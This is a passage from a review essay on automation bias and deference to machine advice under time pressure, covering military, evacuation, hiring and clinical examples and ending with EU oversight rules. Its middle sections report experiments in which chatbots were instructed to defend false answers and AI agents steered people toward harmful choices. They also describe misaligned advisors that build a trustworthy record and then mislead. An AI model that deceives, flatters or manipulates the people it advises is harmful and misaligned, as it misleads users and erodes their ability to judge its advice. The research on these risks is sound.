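Writers on military AI often cite these losses as examples of automation bias. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, says excessive trust probably caused some Patriot incidents in which operators failed to override a false identification. His explanation is close to the hypothesis. In fast and confusing situations, people may feel they have no choice but to trust the machine, and Enemark regards this trust as forced and therefore false.

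The official investigations suggest that deference to the Patriot was closer to a policy. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators learned to trust its software. A crew with this training may have had no particular faith in machines and was doing what the army had taught it to do, as a pilot does when she obeys a collision alert.

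The inquiry thought that the Tornado's identification signal had probably also failed, and the criteria for recognising hostile missiles were too broad. Nobody knows what the crews would have done if a human radar operator had reported a missile with a minute to spare, but they might well have fired.

Cases like these also reach the public because they ended badly. Occasions when a crew correctly trusted or overrode the system attract much less attention. The Patriot losses show that deference to a machine under a deadline can kill people, but they are not evidence that the crews deferred *because* the advice came from a machine.

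### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) came closer to a real emergency in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. Participants followed a robot to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. While they were in the room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up and labelled as an emergency guide, pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the marked door they had used to come in.

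All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it fail a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tried more obvious failures with a few more participants. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people followed it or stayed beside it instead of leaving the way they had entered.

The result is striking partly because earlier experiments suggested the opposite. In studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people abandoned a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner found that trust in a robot guide fell by about half after it performed badly in a virtual maze. But in a real, smoky corridor, a robot's poor performance seems not to have affected what people did.

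Urgency is a natural explanation for why participants followed the robot, but there are others. The robot was labelled as an emergency guide, so participants may have assumed that the building's managers had put it there for that purpose. They would then have been deferring to the institution, as most people probably would if they followed a stranger in a fire warden's jacket. They had also just spent several minutes following the robot because the experimenters asked them to. The study did not test a human guide in the smoke, or include a comparison group that had to leave the building without hurrying.

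### Whether high stakes make people careful

High stakes can make people more careful, as the threat of losing money did in Haduong and Smith's experiment. In both drone experiments, participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the people on the ground as civilians. Changing their minds then meant agreeing to kill those people, so the imagined stakes seem to have made participants more cautious about the machine's advice where a mistake would be worst.

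But checking takes time, and emergencies tend to combine high stakes with short deadlines. In Chaiken's model of persuasion, people examine the evidence until they are as confident as they want to be. High stakes raise the confidence they want, while a deadline limits the confidence they can reach by themselves. Suppose a physician wants to be 95% sure before she sends a patient home. She can reach that level by studying the tracing for ten minutes. If she has only ten seconds, her own reading makes her just 70% sure, and only a quick second opinion can raise her confidence further.

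On this account, high stakes would make people more careful when they have time and more deferential when they don't. That could explain why participants with time to think hesitated over killing civilians, while people surrounded by smoke followed a robot they had seen fail. This is still a guess, because the two experiments differ in almost every other way. A proper test would vary both the stakes and the deadline. It would also compare machine advice with human advice, since a person who urgently wants a second opinion may take it from anyone.

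Simulations have a more basic limitation, because checking the robot's answer takes real effort but a mistake kills no one. A participant who wants to finish early has good reason to accept the answer. Reversal rates of 58% and 67% may therefore overstate how often trained operators would change their decisions in a real strike. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures and was not particularly stressful, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

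Simulations with students could also understate how much real operators defer. Operators may follow the system to protect themselves in a later inquiry, because a commander expects them to fire, or because they were trained to trust the software. Students in a simulation face none of these pressures.

Simulations are better for comparing conditions than for predicting rates. If a simulated strike showed that a deadline raised deference to an AI by 20 points and to a human analyst by 5, the difference would be informative even if both figures were too high for real operators. None of the experiments on strikes, aircraft identification or evacuation made that comparison. Pilots provide the best data from situations with real consequences, and many of them responded too weakly to a machine whose instructions they were legally required to follow.

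## What happens when the machine's advice is wrong or misaligned

When a machine's advice is wrong, the harm depends on how often people under time pressure follow it and on which decisions the errors affect.

Some advisors err by accident, as when ECG software misreads a trace because the patient moved, which could happen with any patient. Others have a constant bias and get the same kind of case wrong every time, as software would if it always missed one type of heart attack. A misaligned advisor gives advice that serves an aim other than that of the person advised. For example, a hospital short of beds might set its ECG software to print "normal" more readily whenever the emergency department is full. The software would then serve the hospital's aim rather than the physician's or the patient's.

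A high rate of agreement with a system can hide how often its warnings don't come true. Catalonia uses a system called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prison inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials defer blindly. They may mostly be agreeing with correct assessments of low-risk inmates, and supervision may stop some high-risk inmates from reoffending.

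Misaligned advice can still be correct. A shopping assistant could recommend a good kettle because the assistant's maker earns a commission on it. Checking accuracy wouldn't detect this, so experiments on steering need another measure. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tests ways of protecting people from manipulative chatbots, uses the share of steered decisions in which people choose the option that the chatbot was set up to favour.

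### The same accuracy, different damage

Suppose a machine advises on 1,000 decisions and is wrong on 50 of them. People make 200 of the decisions in a hurry and 800 with time to think. They follow wrong advice 80% of the time when rushed and 40% of the time when not. Without the wrong advice, they would have decided correctly.

| Where the 50 errors fall | Wrong unhurried decisions | Wrong rushed decisions | Total |
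|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all decisions | 40 × 0.4 = 16 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 24 |
| All on rushed decisions | 0 | 50 × 0.8 = 40 | 40 |
| All on unhurried decisions | 50 × 0.4 = 20 | 0 | 20 |

If *r* of the 50 errors fall on rushed decisions, then

$$\text{wrong decisions}=0.4(50-r)+0.8r=20+0.4r$$

Accuracy is 95% in every row, even though one advisor causes 24 wrong decisions and another causes 40. A check on the machine could easily miss this difference too. If all the errors fell on rushed decisions, the advice on those decisions would be only 75% accurate, but an inspector who reviewed 100 unhurried ones would find no errors. The inspector would have to measure accuracy on rushed decisions separately to detect the problem.

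Such a pattern would show where the harm is, but not that the advisor was misaligned. The hospital that wanted to free its beds would produce it, but so would a crowded department where staff attached the electrodes carelessly and gave the software worse traces to read.

The deadline causes the extra damage, and the machine label may not contribute to it. If a human advisor made the same errors and people followed the advice at the same rates, there would also be 40 wrong decisions. If hurried people followed the human's wrong advice only 60% of the time, there would be 30. The 10 additional wrong decisions with the machine would then be due to the interaction between the label and the deadline.

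### Wrong advice under an AI or a human label

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which participants decided whether each of 16 applicants met the criteria for a job. Two of the experiments, one with 370 students and one with 242 human resources employees, varied the label on the advice. Recruiters often spend less than a minute on a résumé, and participants had up to 45 seconds to review each one. Some worked without advice, while others saw a prescreening result labelled as coming from either a new colleague, Julia Schmid, or a program called AI-Hire. The advice was right three quarters of the time.

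Wrong advice lowered accuracy well below that of people working alone, and the label made little difference. Among the students, those with human-labelled advice did slightly better, which Cecil and colleagues interpret as a tendency towards algorithm aversion. But the label estimate in their statistical model applies to résumés with wrong advice, where the odds of a correct decision were 1.35 times as high under the human label. Aversion to AI should have had the opposite effect, by protecting students from the AI's mistakes. Wrong advice may therefore have done slightly more harm when students thought it came from an AI. The evidence for this is weak, since the effect was no longer significant after adjusting for participants' attitudes and experience, and the corresponding figure for the employees, 1.14, could easily be due to chance.

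Everyone in those two experiments had the same time limit, so they can't show what the limit did. Later experiments in the series, which used only AI-labelled advice, allowed 60 seconds per résumé and then unlimited time:

| Participants and time per résumé | Correct without advice | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 45 seconds | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% | 10.6 points |
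| Employees, 45 seconds | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% | 12.3 points |
| Students, 60 seconds | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% | 9.5 points |
| Students, no limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 10.6 points |

Wrong advice lowered students' scores by about 10 points whether or not they had a time limit. This is evidence against the idea that a deadline makes a machine's mistakes much more harmful. The time limits do seem to have created pressure, because participants complained about both. But Cecil and colleagues did not assign people to time limits at random, and only 143 students took part without one. The data are consistent with the harm being at least 7 points larger or smaller under a time limit.

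In ethical decisions, people may give less weight to what they learn about an advisor when the advisor is a machine. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) asked participants to imagine dilemmas such as choosing between a friend and a better-qualified stranger for a job. After an advisor told them it was acceptable or unacceptable to favour the friend, participants rated their inclination from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger).

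In the first study, with 633 people, the advisor was either an impartial human or an algorithm modelled on the judgments of impartial humans. The content of the advice shifted ratings by 16 points when it came from the human and 13 when it came from the algorithm. The difference between the two shifts has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the study found no effect of the label but could have missed a fairly large one.

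The next two studies gave people less reason to trust the algorithm. In one, participants learned that nobody knew what its advice was based on, and they followed it anyway. In the other, the human advisor was a convicted criminal and the algorithm imitated convicted criminals. Participants disregarded the convict but still followed the algorithm.

If this last result is right, a machine label can make people distrust bad advice less than they would if the same advice came from a person. Participants may also have had a better reason to treat the two differently, since an algorithm based on many convicts might average out their individual quirks, while a single convict could believe anything. The target was only 50 participants per condition, so the contrast needs a larger replication. It is still the strongest hint in these experiments that the machine label matters most when people have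 a reason to be suspicious.

### Advice with a hidden interest behind it

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) studied advice from people who stood to gain from it, whereas nobody gained when the résumé advice was wrong. Participants rolled a die in private and earned 50 pence for each point they reported, so they could lie without anyone finding out. Other people had written advice for them beforehand. Some of these advisors could earn £3 if a reader reported a six, but they were not allowed to mention this. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an early open-source language model, on this advice to produce similar texts.

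Honest reports would average 3.5. Among the 1,817 participants, those who received no advice averaged 3.98, so some lied even without advice. When participants did not know whether a human or an AI had written the advice, the average rose to 4.59 after AI-written advice that encouraged dishonesty and to 4.58 after human-written advice that did the same. The average was 4.61 when participants were told that an AI had written the advice. Participants guessed who had written the advice no better than chance.

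In Leib and colleagues' study, advice that encouraged honesty had no detectable effect, whoever wrote it. People seem to have followed only the advice that suited them. A misaligned advisor may therefore have the most influence when its aim matches something the user already wants. A physician with a full waiting room would like a trace to be normal, so she might accept a wrong "normal" more readily than a wrong alarm. The study did not put anyone under time pressure, so applying its findings to hurried people is speculative.

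### When the bias stays after the machine has gone

People can also learn a machine's bias and go on repeating it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which participants saw squares filled with dark and light cells and diagnosed an invented disease according to which colour was more common. Some participants also saw a verdict above each square, supposedly from an AI. In the first two experiments, the verdict was right on 50 of 60 squares. All ten errors were on squares with a 40/60 split between dark and light, which people working alone nearly always got right.

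In the second experiment, people with the AI misclassified 35% of these squares, while people without it misclassified 6%. Everyone then continued without the AI. The error rate among those who had used it fell to 18%, still well above the other group's 5%. In the third experiment, the rate barely fell, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it.

The bias also spread to new cases. Some squares in the later phase were split exactly 50/50, so they had no correct answer. People who had used the AI tended to classify these squares in the direction of its earlier errors. In the second experiment, they did so on an average of 2.91 of 5 squares, compared with 2.15 for people who had not used it.

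In the third experiment, about 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. They may have concluded that the AI was unreliable in general without working out which squares it got wrong. They would not have learned such a rule from an equally accurate advisor that made random errors, so a constant bias can do lasting damage that random errors do not.

Vicente and Matute did not include a human advisor or vary the time available. People might learn a bias just as readily from a human. If hurried people follow biased advice more often, they may also learn more of the bias and carry it into later decisions made without time pressure, but no experiment here tested that.

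### Chatbots instructed to mislead

The verdicts in those experiments were fixed in advance and came without argument. A language model can defend a false answer and respond to objections. Jones and colleagues had chatbots do this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

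The third experiment set the hardest test for the chatbot. On the fifth question, it always argued for a false answer, and the participant had originally given the right one with about 95% confidence. On the previous four questions, the chatbot had argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the other half did not. These are the shares who adopted the false answer on the fifth question:

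| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Participants who learned the correct answers | Participants who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

About 3% would have switched by chance. People who learned the correct answers were much less likely to follow a chatbot that had always been wrong, but they were the most likely to follow one that had been right until then. That chatbot was 80% accurate over the five questions, and it had built up its record on questions where the correct answer fit its instructions. A misaligned advisor could build a similar record by giving good advice on ordinary decisions and bad advice only on those that affect its goals.

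People who never learned the correct answers did not reliably distinguish the two chatbots. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Emergency physicians often lack this feedback too.

Even when people realised that a chatbot was often wrong, they could not tell why. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the advisor had simply made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. When a chatbot had misled them four times, they rated the two explanations about equally likely, with averages of 5.7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions to mislead on a seven-point scale, although the model could have answered correctly if asked to.

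The chatbots were also better than people at defending falsehoods. In the fourth experiment, some participants had a human advisor who was given the same instructions as the chatbot. On the final question, human advisors persuaded participants 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The chatbot persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. Its advantage was larger for falsehoods (30 points) than for truths (13 points), but this difference was not statistically significant. One reason for the chatbot's advantage may be that the human advisors often lacked the knowledge to make a wrong answer sound plausible.

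In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5 conceded in some of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer, especially when the participant disagreed. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. Part of the change came from dropping the questions that had produced the most concessions, but Jones and colleagues think the newer model was probably also better at following its instructions. Such an improvement also makes a model more likely to follow bad instructions.

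*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 participants in which AI agents tried to steer people towards harmful options in financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. The manipulation significantly affected both people's choices and how they rated the options afterwards. Agents with only a manipulative objective could be as effective as agents that also used established psychological strategies, so misleading people this way may take little expertise.

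An advisor that agrees with people may be able to mislead them without arousing much suspicion. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, chatbots that flattered the participant in their first message were more likely to succeed, although the researchers did not assign flattery at random. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with either ChatGPT or another participant. ChatGPT endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, and the human advisors did so in 47%. People who thought their advisor agreed with them more also found it less manipulative, whether the advisor was ChatGPT or a human.

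### How much is left for the label to explain

The conversations in the experiments by Jones and colleagues mix the effect of the label with the effect of the arguments. The researchers referred to both humans and chatbots as "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to the chatbot in the fourth experiment recognised it as an AI, probably because it wrote so much so fast.

Two of their other results suggest that participants were persuaded mostly by the arguments. In the third experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a message saying that the "LLM Assistant" gave a certain answer as correct. On the final question, 17% of them adopted the false answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, even though the message had the clearer machine label. In the fourth experiment, about half of the participants with a human advisor wrongly believed that it was an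 AI. They adopted its answer about as often as those who knew it was human. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the label, because the advisors were all human. But participants formed these beliefs during the conversation, and an unusually fluent advisor might have seemed more like a machine.

Random assignment of labels avoids that problem. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They labelled each message as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled.

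The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label's effect was about 1 point smaller than the human label's, with a margin of error from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. Even if it were 0.8 points larger, the word "AI" would account for less than a tenth of the persuasion. Almost everyone shown the AI label believed it, so inattention can't explain the result. However, these messages weren't false, and people might look harder at the source of a claim that seems doubtful.

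The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes several experiments in which people rated a message or its source lower when told that an AI wrote it. In one of them, people judged the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Ratings and behaviour also differed in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisors (by 0.92 standard deviations), yet they gave away an average of £25.80 of a possible £97 prize after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences in donations were not statistically significant. One reason may be that ChatGPT and the human advisors suggested nearly the same amount when they named a figure.

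Only one of these experiments varied the label and the argument independently. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without reasons, attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". ChatGPT had actually given both answers to versions of the same question, so its advice was close to arbitrary.

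| Source of the advice | Would push, advised to | Would push, advised not to | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The advice strongly influenced participants under both labels, and giving reasons did not increase its effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it. This may explain why reasons mattered much more to Jones and colleagues' participants, who had to abandon a factual answer they were sure of.

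Krügel and colleagues found no significant differences between the sources. But averaged over both forms of advice, ChatGPT's influence was about 10 points smaller than the moral advisor's. The margin of error is about 9 points, by a rough calculation from the published percentages and group sizes, so participants may have been slightly averse to the machine. Any such aversion would be small compared with the influence of the advice itself, which was about 50 points even with the ChatGPT label.

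When the content is the same, labelling bad or arbitrary advice as machine-generated seems to add little to its influence and may sometimes reduce it. The convict experiment is the main exception. A person misled by a chatbot is more likely to have been swayed by its arguments, or by the relief of having an answer, than by the fact that it is a machine.

### The step to people in a hurry

Very little of this evidence comes from people under time pressure. Cecil and colleagues imposed tight deadlines but did not randomise them. Jones and colleagues capped each conversation at five minutes, but conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes, so the cap was hardly a constraint. The experiments on dishonesty, policy messages, moral dilemmas, donations and inherited bias did not vary the time available. Any conclusion about how hurried people respond to misaligned advice is therefore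 an inference.

A deadline may make people more vulnerable to wrong advice if it makes them less confident in their own answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the chatbot's answer was independent of its record. When people were 50% confident in their own answer, the chatbot persuaded them of true and false answers about equally often. When they were 90% confident, it did about 17 points better with true answers, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. A deadline that stopped people from working out their own answer could remove this protection, but only if it made them less sure. The ten-second timer did not make Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists less sure.

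But a deadline also leaves less time for the advisor's arguments. Bare messages persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, so cutting a conversation short might protect some people. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not clearly make people follow faulty advice more often. A hurried person may be safer from a chatbot that needs several messages to persuade them than from a wrong one-word answer. Without arguments, the label could also account for a larger share of the advice's influence, even if people deferred less overall.

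## What reduces harmful deference when time is short

A useful remedy makes people reject more wrong advice without making them reject much good advice. For people in a hurry, it also has to work in the time they have. Researchers have tested several remedies, but mostly without comparing hurried and unhurried people.

It is easy to overlook the good advice that a remedy makes people reject. Suppose software advises on 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 900 of them. A warning makes staff reject 50% of its wrong advice instead of 20%, but also 10% of its right advice instead of 5%. The warning prevents 30 mistakes and causes 45. If the advice is right with probability *q*, a remedy reduces mistakes only when

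$$(1-q)\times\text{rise in wrong advice rejected}>q\times\text{rise in right advice rejected}$$

If software is right 90% of the time, rejecting one more percentage point of its right advice cancels out the benefit of rejecting nine more points of its wrong advice. A hospital might still want the warning, since a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary test.

Hiding that advice comes from a machine would probably not help much, because people also follow wrong advice when they think a person gave it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Howard and colleagues in which people trusted an AI's judgment more than another person's but performed about equally well with either.

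### Payment and feedback

In the third study by Shaw and Nave, 450 people solved the same kind of puzzles with an optional chatbot. For each correct answer, 238 participants earned $0.20 and an entry into a $20 lottery. They also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got no bonus or feedback.

| Study 3 | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed, once opened | 87.6% | 92.2% |
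| Faulty advice rejected, once opened | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct answers, correct advice available | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers, faulty advice available | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers on the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected more faulty advice and followed more correct advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart. They still followed more than half of the faulty advice.

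Much of the improvement may have had little to do with the chatbot. Accuracy rose by about 22 points on the puzzle that people worked on alone, more than it rose with either correct or faulty advice. People who can solve a puzzle can also recognise a wrong answer to it. The feedback may have taught them that the obvious answer was usually wrong, which would help less with ordinary problems.

The same people received both the bonus and the feedback, so we can't tell from the study which one helped. In Haduong and Smith's study, the threat of losing money barely changed accuracy, which is a reason to credit the feedback. But feedback can also backfire, as it did for participants in Jones and colleagues' study whose chatbot had been right until the last question.

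Shaw and Nave set no deadline in this study, and money may work partly by making people check the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check an aid's advice with a calculator for a small penalty. When more money depended on a decision, they rejected more wrong advice, but they also checked more often and reported a heavier workload. People with only ten seconds to decide may want to check just as much but not have time.

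### Showing how the machine reached its advice

Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. Participants made more accurate decisions with a more transparent display, which revealed more of the reasoning behind the advice. They made less accurate decisions under the shorter limit, and transparency did not reduce that loss.

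Transparency may still help people in a hurry. Suppose a deadline cuts accuracy from 80% to 70% with a plain display and from 86% to 76% with a transparent one. Accuracy falls 10 points either way, but hurried people are more accurate with the transparent display.

Transparency is less convincing as a remedy for following wrong advice. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the gain in the earlier experiment came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice, and transparency made people more inclined to agree with the advice. They also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

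In one experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. A transparent display showed which environmental factors the aid had considered and how it expected them to affect each of two plans. Students made better, faster decisions with this display.

The gain in speed is surprising because explanations usually take time to read, but the display probably saved the students some calculation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A projected fuel cost is quick to compare with a map, but a written justification like those in Haduong and Smith's experiment takes longer to check. The effort of checking may also be why explanations failed in the personnel selection experiments by Cecil and colleagues.

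Even a good display may not help everyone. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people need good control of their attention to use the extra information a display provides, and a deadline makes attention harder to control.

Another approach is to give people the information and withhold the recommendation. In the crisis-line experiment by Adam and colleagues, a flag without a recommendation left decisions unbiased. But in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people choosing vehicles were slower and less accurate without a recommendation, and that the additional information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Withholding recommendations may therefore work better when the advisor is biased than when it is generally good, and it slows decisions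 in either case.

### Making people think first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove,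 in an analysis of 199 people:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 16 points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which implies that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. This loss seems to have nearly cancelled the gain from rejecting wrong advice, although a 5-point fall could be due to chance. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the rate of following wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

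Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the help most. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forced reflection made automation bias worse in some studies. It is also unclear whether forced reflection protects people from a misaligned chatbot. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of it, as of August 2026, against manipulation in longer conversations.

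### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Kokje and colleagues tested gentler versions in three face-matching experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's verdict beside each pair of faces or had to press a key to see it. They pressed the key for 26.5% of the pairs. When they did, they followed the verdict more often than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they pressed it when they were undecided. When they didn't press it, they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its correct verdicts. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

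The second experiment always showed the AI's verdict but let people request a score for how similar the faces were. People who asked for the score tended to follow the AI less, even when it was right. They may have asked because they already doubted the verdict.

In the third experiment, 86 people judged each pair alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. In these disagreements, they distinguished well between right and wrong advice, switching to the AI's answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong (calculated from the published shares). Final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's own but not significantly better than when the verdict appeared from the start.

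This arrangement can't catch a mistake the person and the AI share. Participants agreed with the AI's wrong verdicts in 2.8% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw every verdict at once. Kokje and colleagues attribute the difference to cases where a person's first judgment matched the AI's error, so no contradiction appeared. But those people would presumably have made the same mistake if they had seen the wrong verdict. Some participants may have looked less carefully because they expected the system to challenge their errors. Each participant saw only three wrong verdicts per arrangement, so the comparison needs repeating.

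The advantage of this arrangement for hurried people is that it rarely interrupts them. By the same calculation, the AI contradicted participants on about 15% of pairs. But participants still had to judge every pair themselves, and Kokje and colleagues set no time limit.

### Why slowing people down conflicts with a deadline

In the evidence-accumulation models, forced reflection should make people gather more evidence before they respond, while a deadline makes them gather less. A person given both has to miss the deadline or reflect less than the designer intended.

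In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation overrelied on it less than those who saw it first. But they were also slower, so they made 0.83 correct decisions per minute instead of 1.08. Answering first is worth the delay if a mistake would be very serious, but not if waiting in the queue puts patients at risk.

If a worker has an average of *T* seconds per case, needs *a* seconds to read and accept the advice, and needs another *c* seconds to check it, the largest share of cases she can check is

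$$f=\frac{T-a}{c}$$

A worker who has an average of 40 seconds per case, and needs 30 seconds to accept the machine's advice and another 60 to check it, can check one case in six. If her employer orders her to check every case, she will fall behind or only pretend to check.

Reminders to be careful don't give people more time either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the system responded to misplaced trust by telling people to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not make their decisions more accurate.

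A heart attack needs immediate treatment, but a hospital can reduce some time pressure by adding staff or giving each physician fewer patients. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time were less anchored to an AI's answer and used more of their own knowledge.

### Work that can be done beforehand

When the deadline can't move, the remaining option is to do some of the thinking in advance, such as deciding which cases to check. Suppose the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the worker can check one case in six. If she picks cases at random, she will catch about 8 errors. If the software marks the sixth of cases where it is least certain, and 30 of the errors are among them, she can catch 30.

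Experiments with confidence markings have been disappointing so far. Buçinca and colleagues gave some participants a confidence figure only when the AI was unsure, and it made no significant difference. Tatasciore and colleagues labelled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident for about half of their students. On the less confident recommendations, these students slowed down and rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice, with no net benefit. They also describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence about ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many in the first group simply disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low.

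These results don't rule out a benefit under time pressure, when a worker can't check everything and has more reason to want guidance. But the markings can help only if they separate right from wrong advice well and people have time to check the marked cases instead of just rejecting them. Markings also offer little protection against a misaligned advisor. For example, a hospital that set its ECG software to print "normal" too readily could also make it print "high confidence".

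Designers can also leave out advice that is likely to do harm. Noti and Chen, whose work Swaroop and colleagues summarise, trained a program to show an AI's prediction about reoffending only when the AI was more likely to be right than the person. This improved the decisions without giving the people making them extra work. However, people may rely more on advice that appears only sometimes. Swaroop and colleagues found this among people without timers, but not clearly among those with them. The program would also have to correctly estimate how accurate people are when hurried.

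People can also prepare by studying the machine's errors, although there is little direct evidence that this works under a deadline. Warnings about overall accuracy are probably too general. In earlier work by Kokje and colleagues, people followed an AI less when told its accuracy was low, even though its real accuracy had not changed. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed that their AI made mistakes and still repeated those mistakes. A physician needs to know which tracings the software gets wrong. Before a shift, she could study cases like those collected by Karim and colleagues, of 42 patients who had heart attacks but whose tracings the software had labelled normal. With practice, she might recognise the dangerous patterns in seconds.

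A rule can specify in advance when to follow a machine. Pilots must follow a collision alert over a controller's conflicting instruction, so they don't have to weigh the two with seconds to go. A hospital could write the opposite kind of rule, for example that no patient with continuing chest pain goes home on a "normal" reading until a second physician has read the tracing. Such rules work only as well as people can carry them out, and many pilots responded to alerts too slowly or too gently. A fixed rule also makes it predictable which cases nobody will check, so an organisation worried about misaligned advice should check some of those at random.

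### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that identify people remotely from biometric data. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

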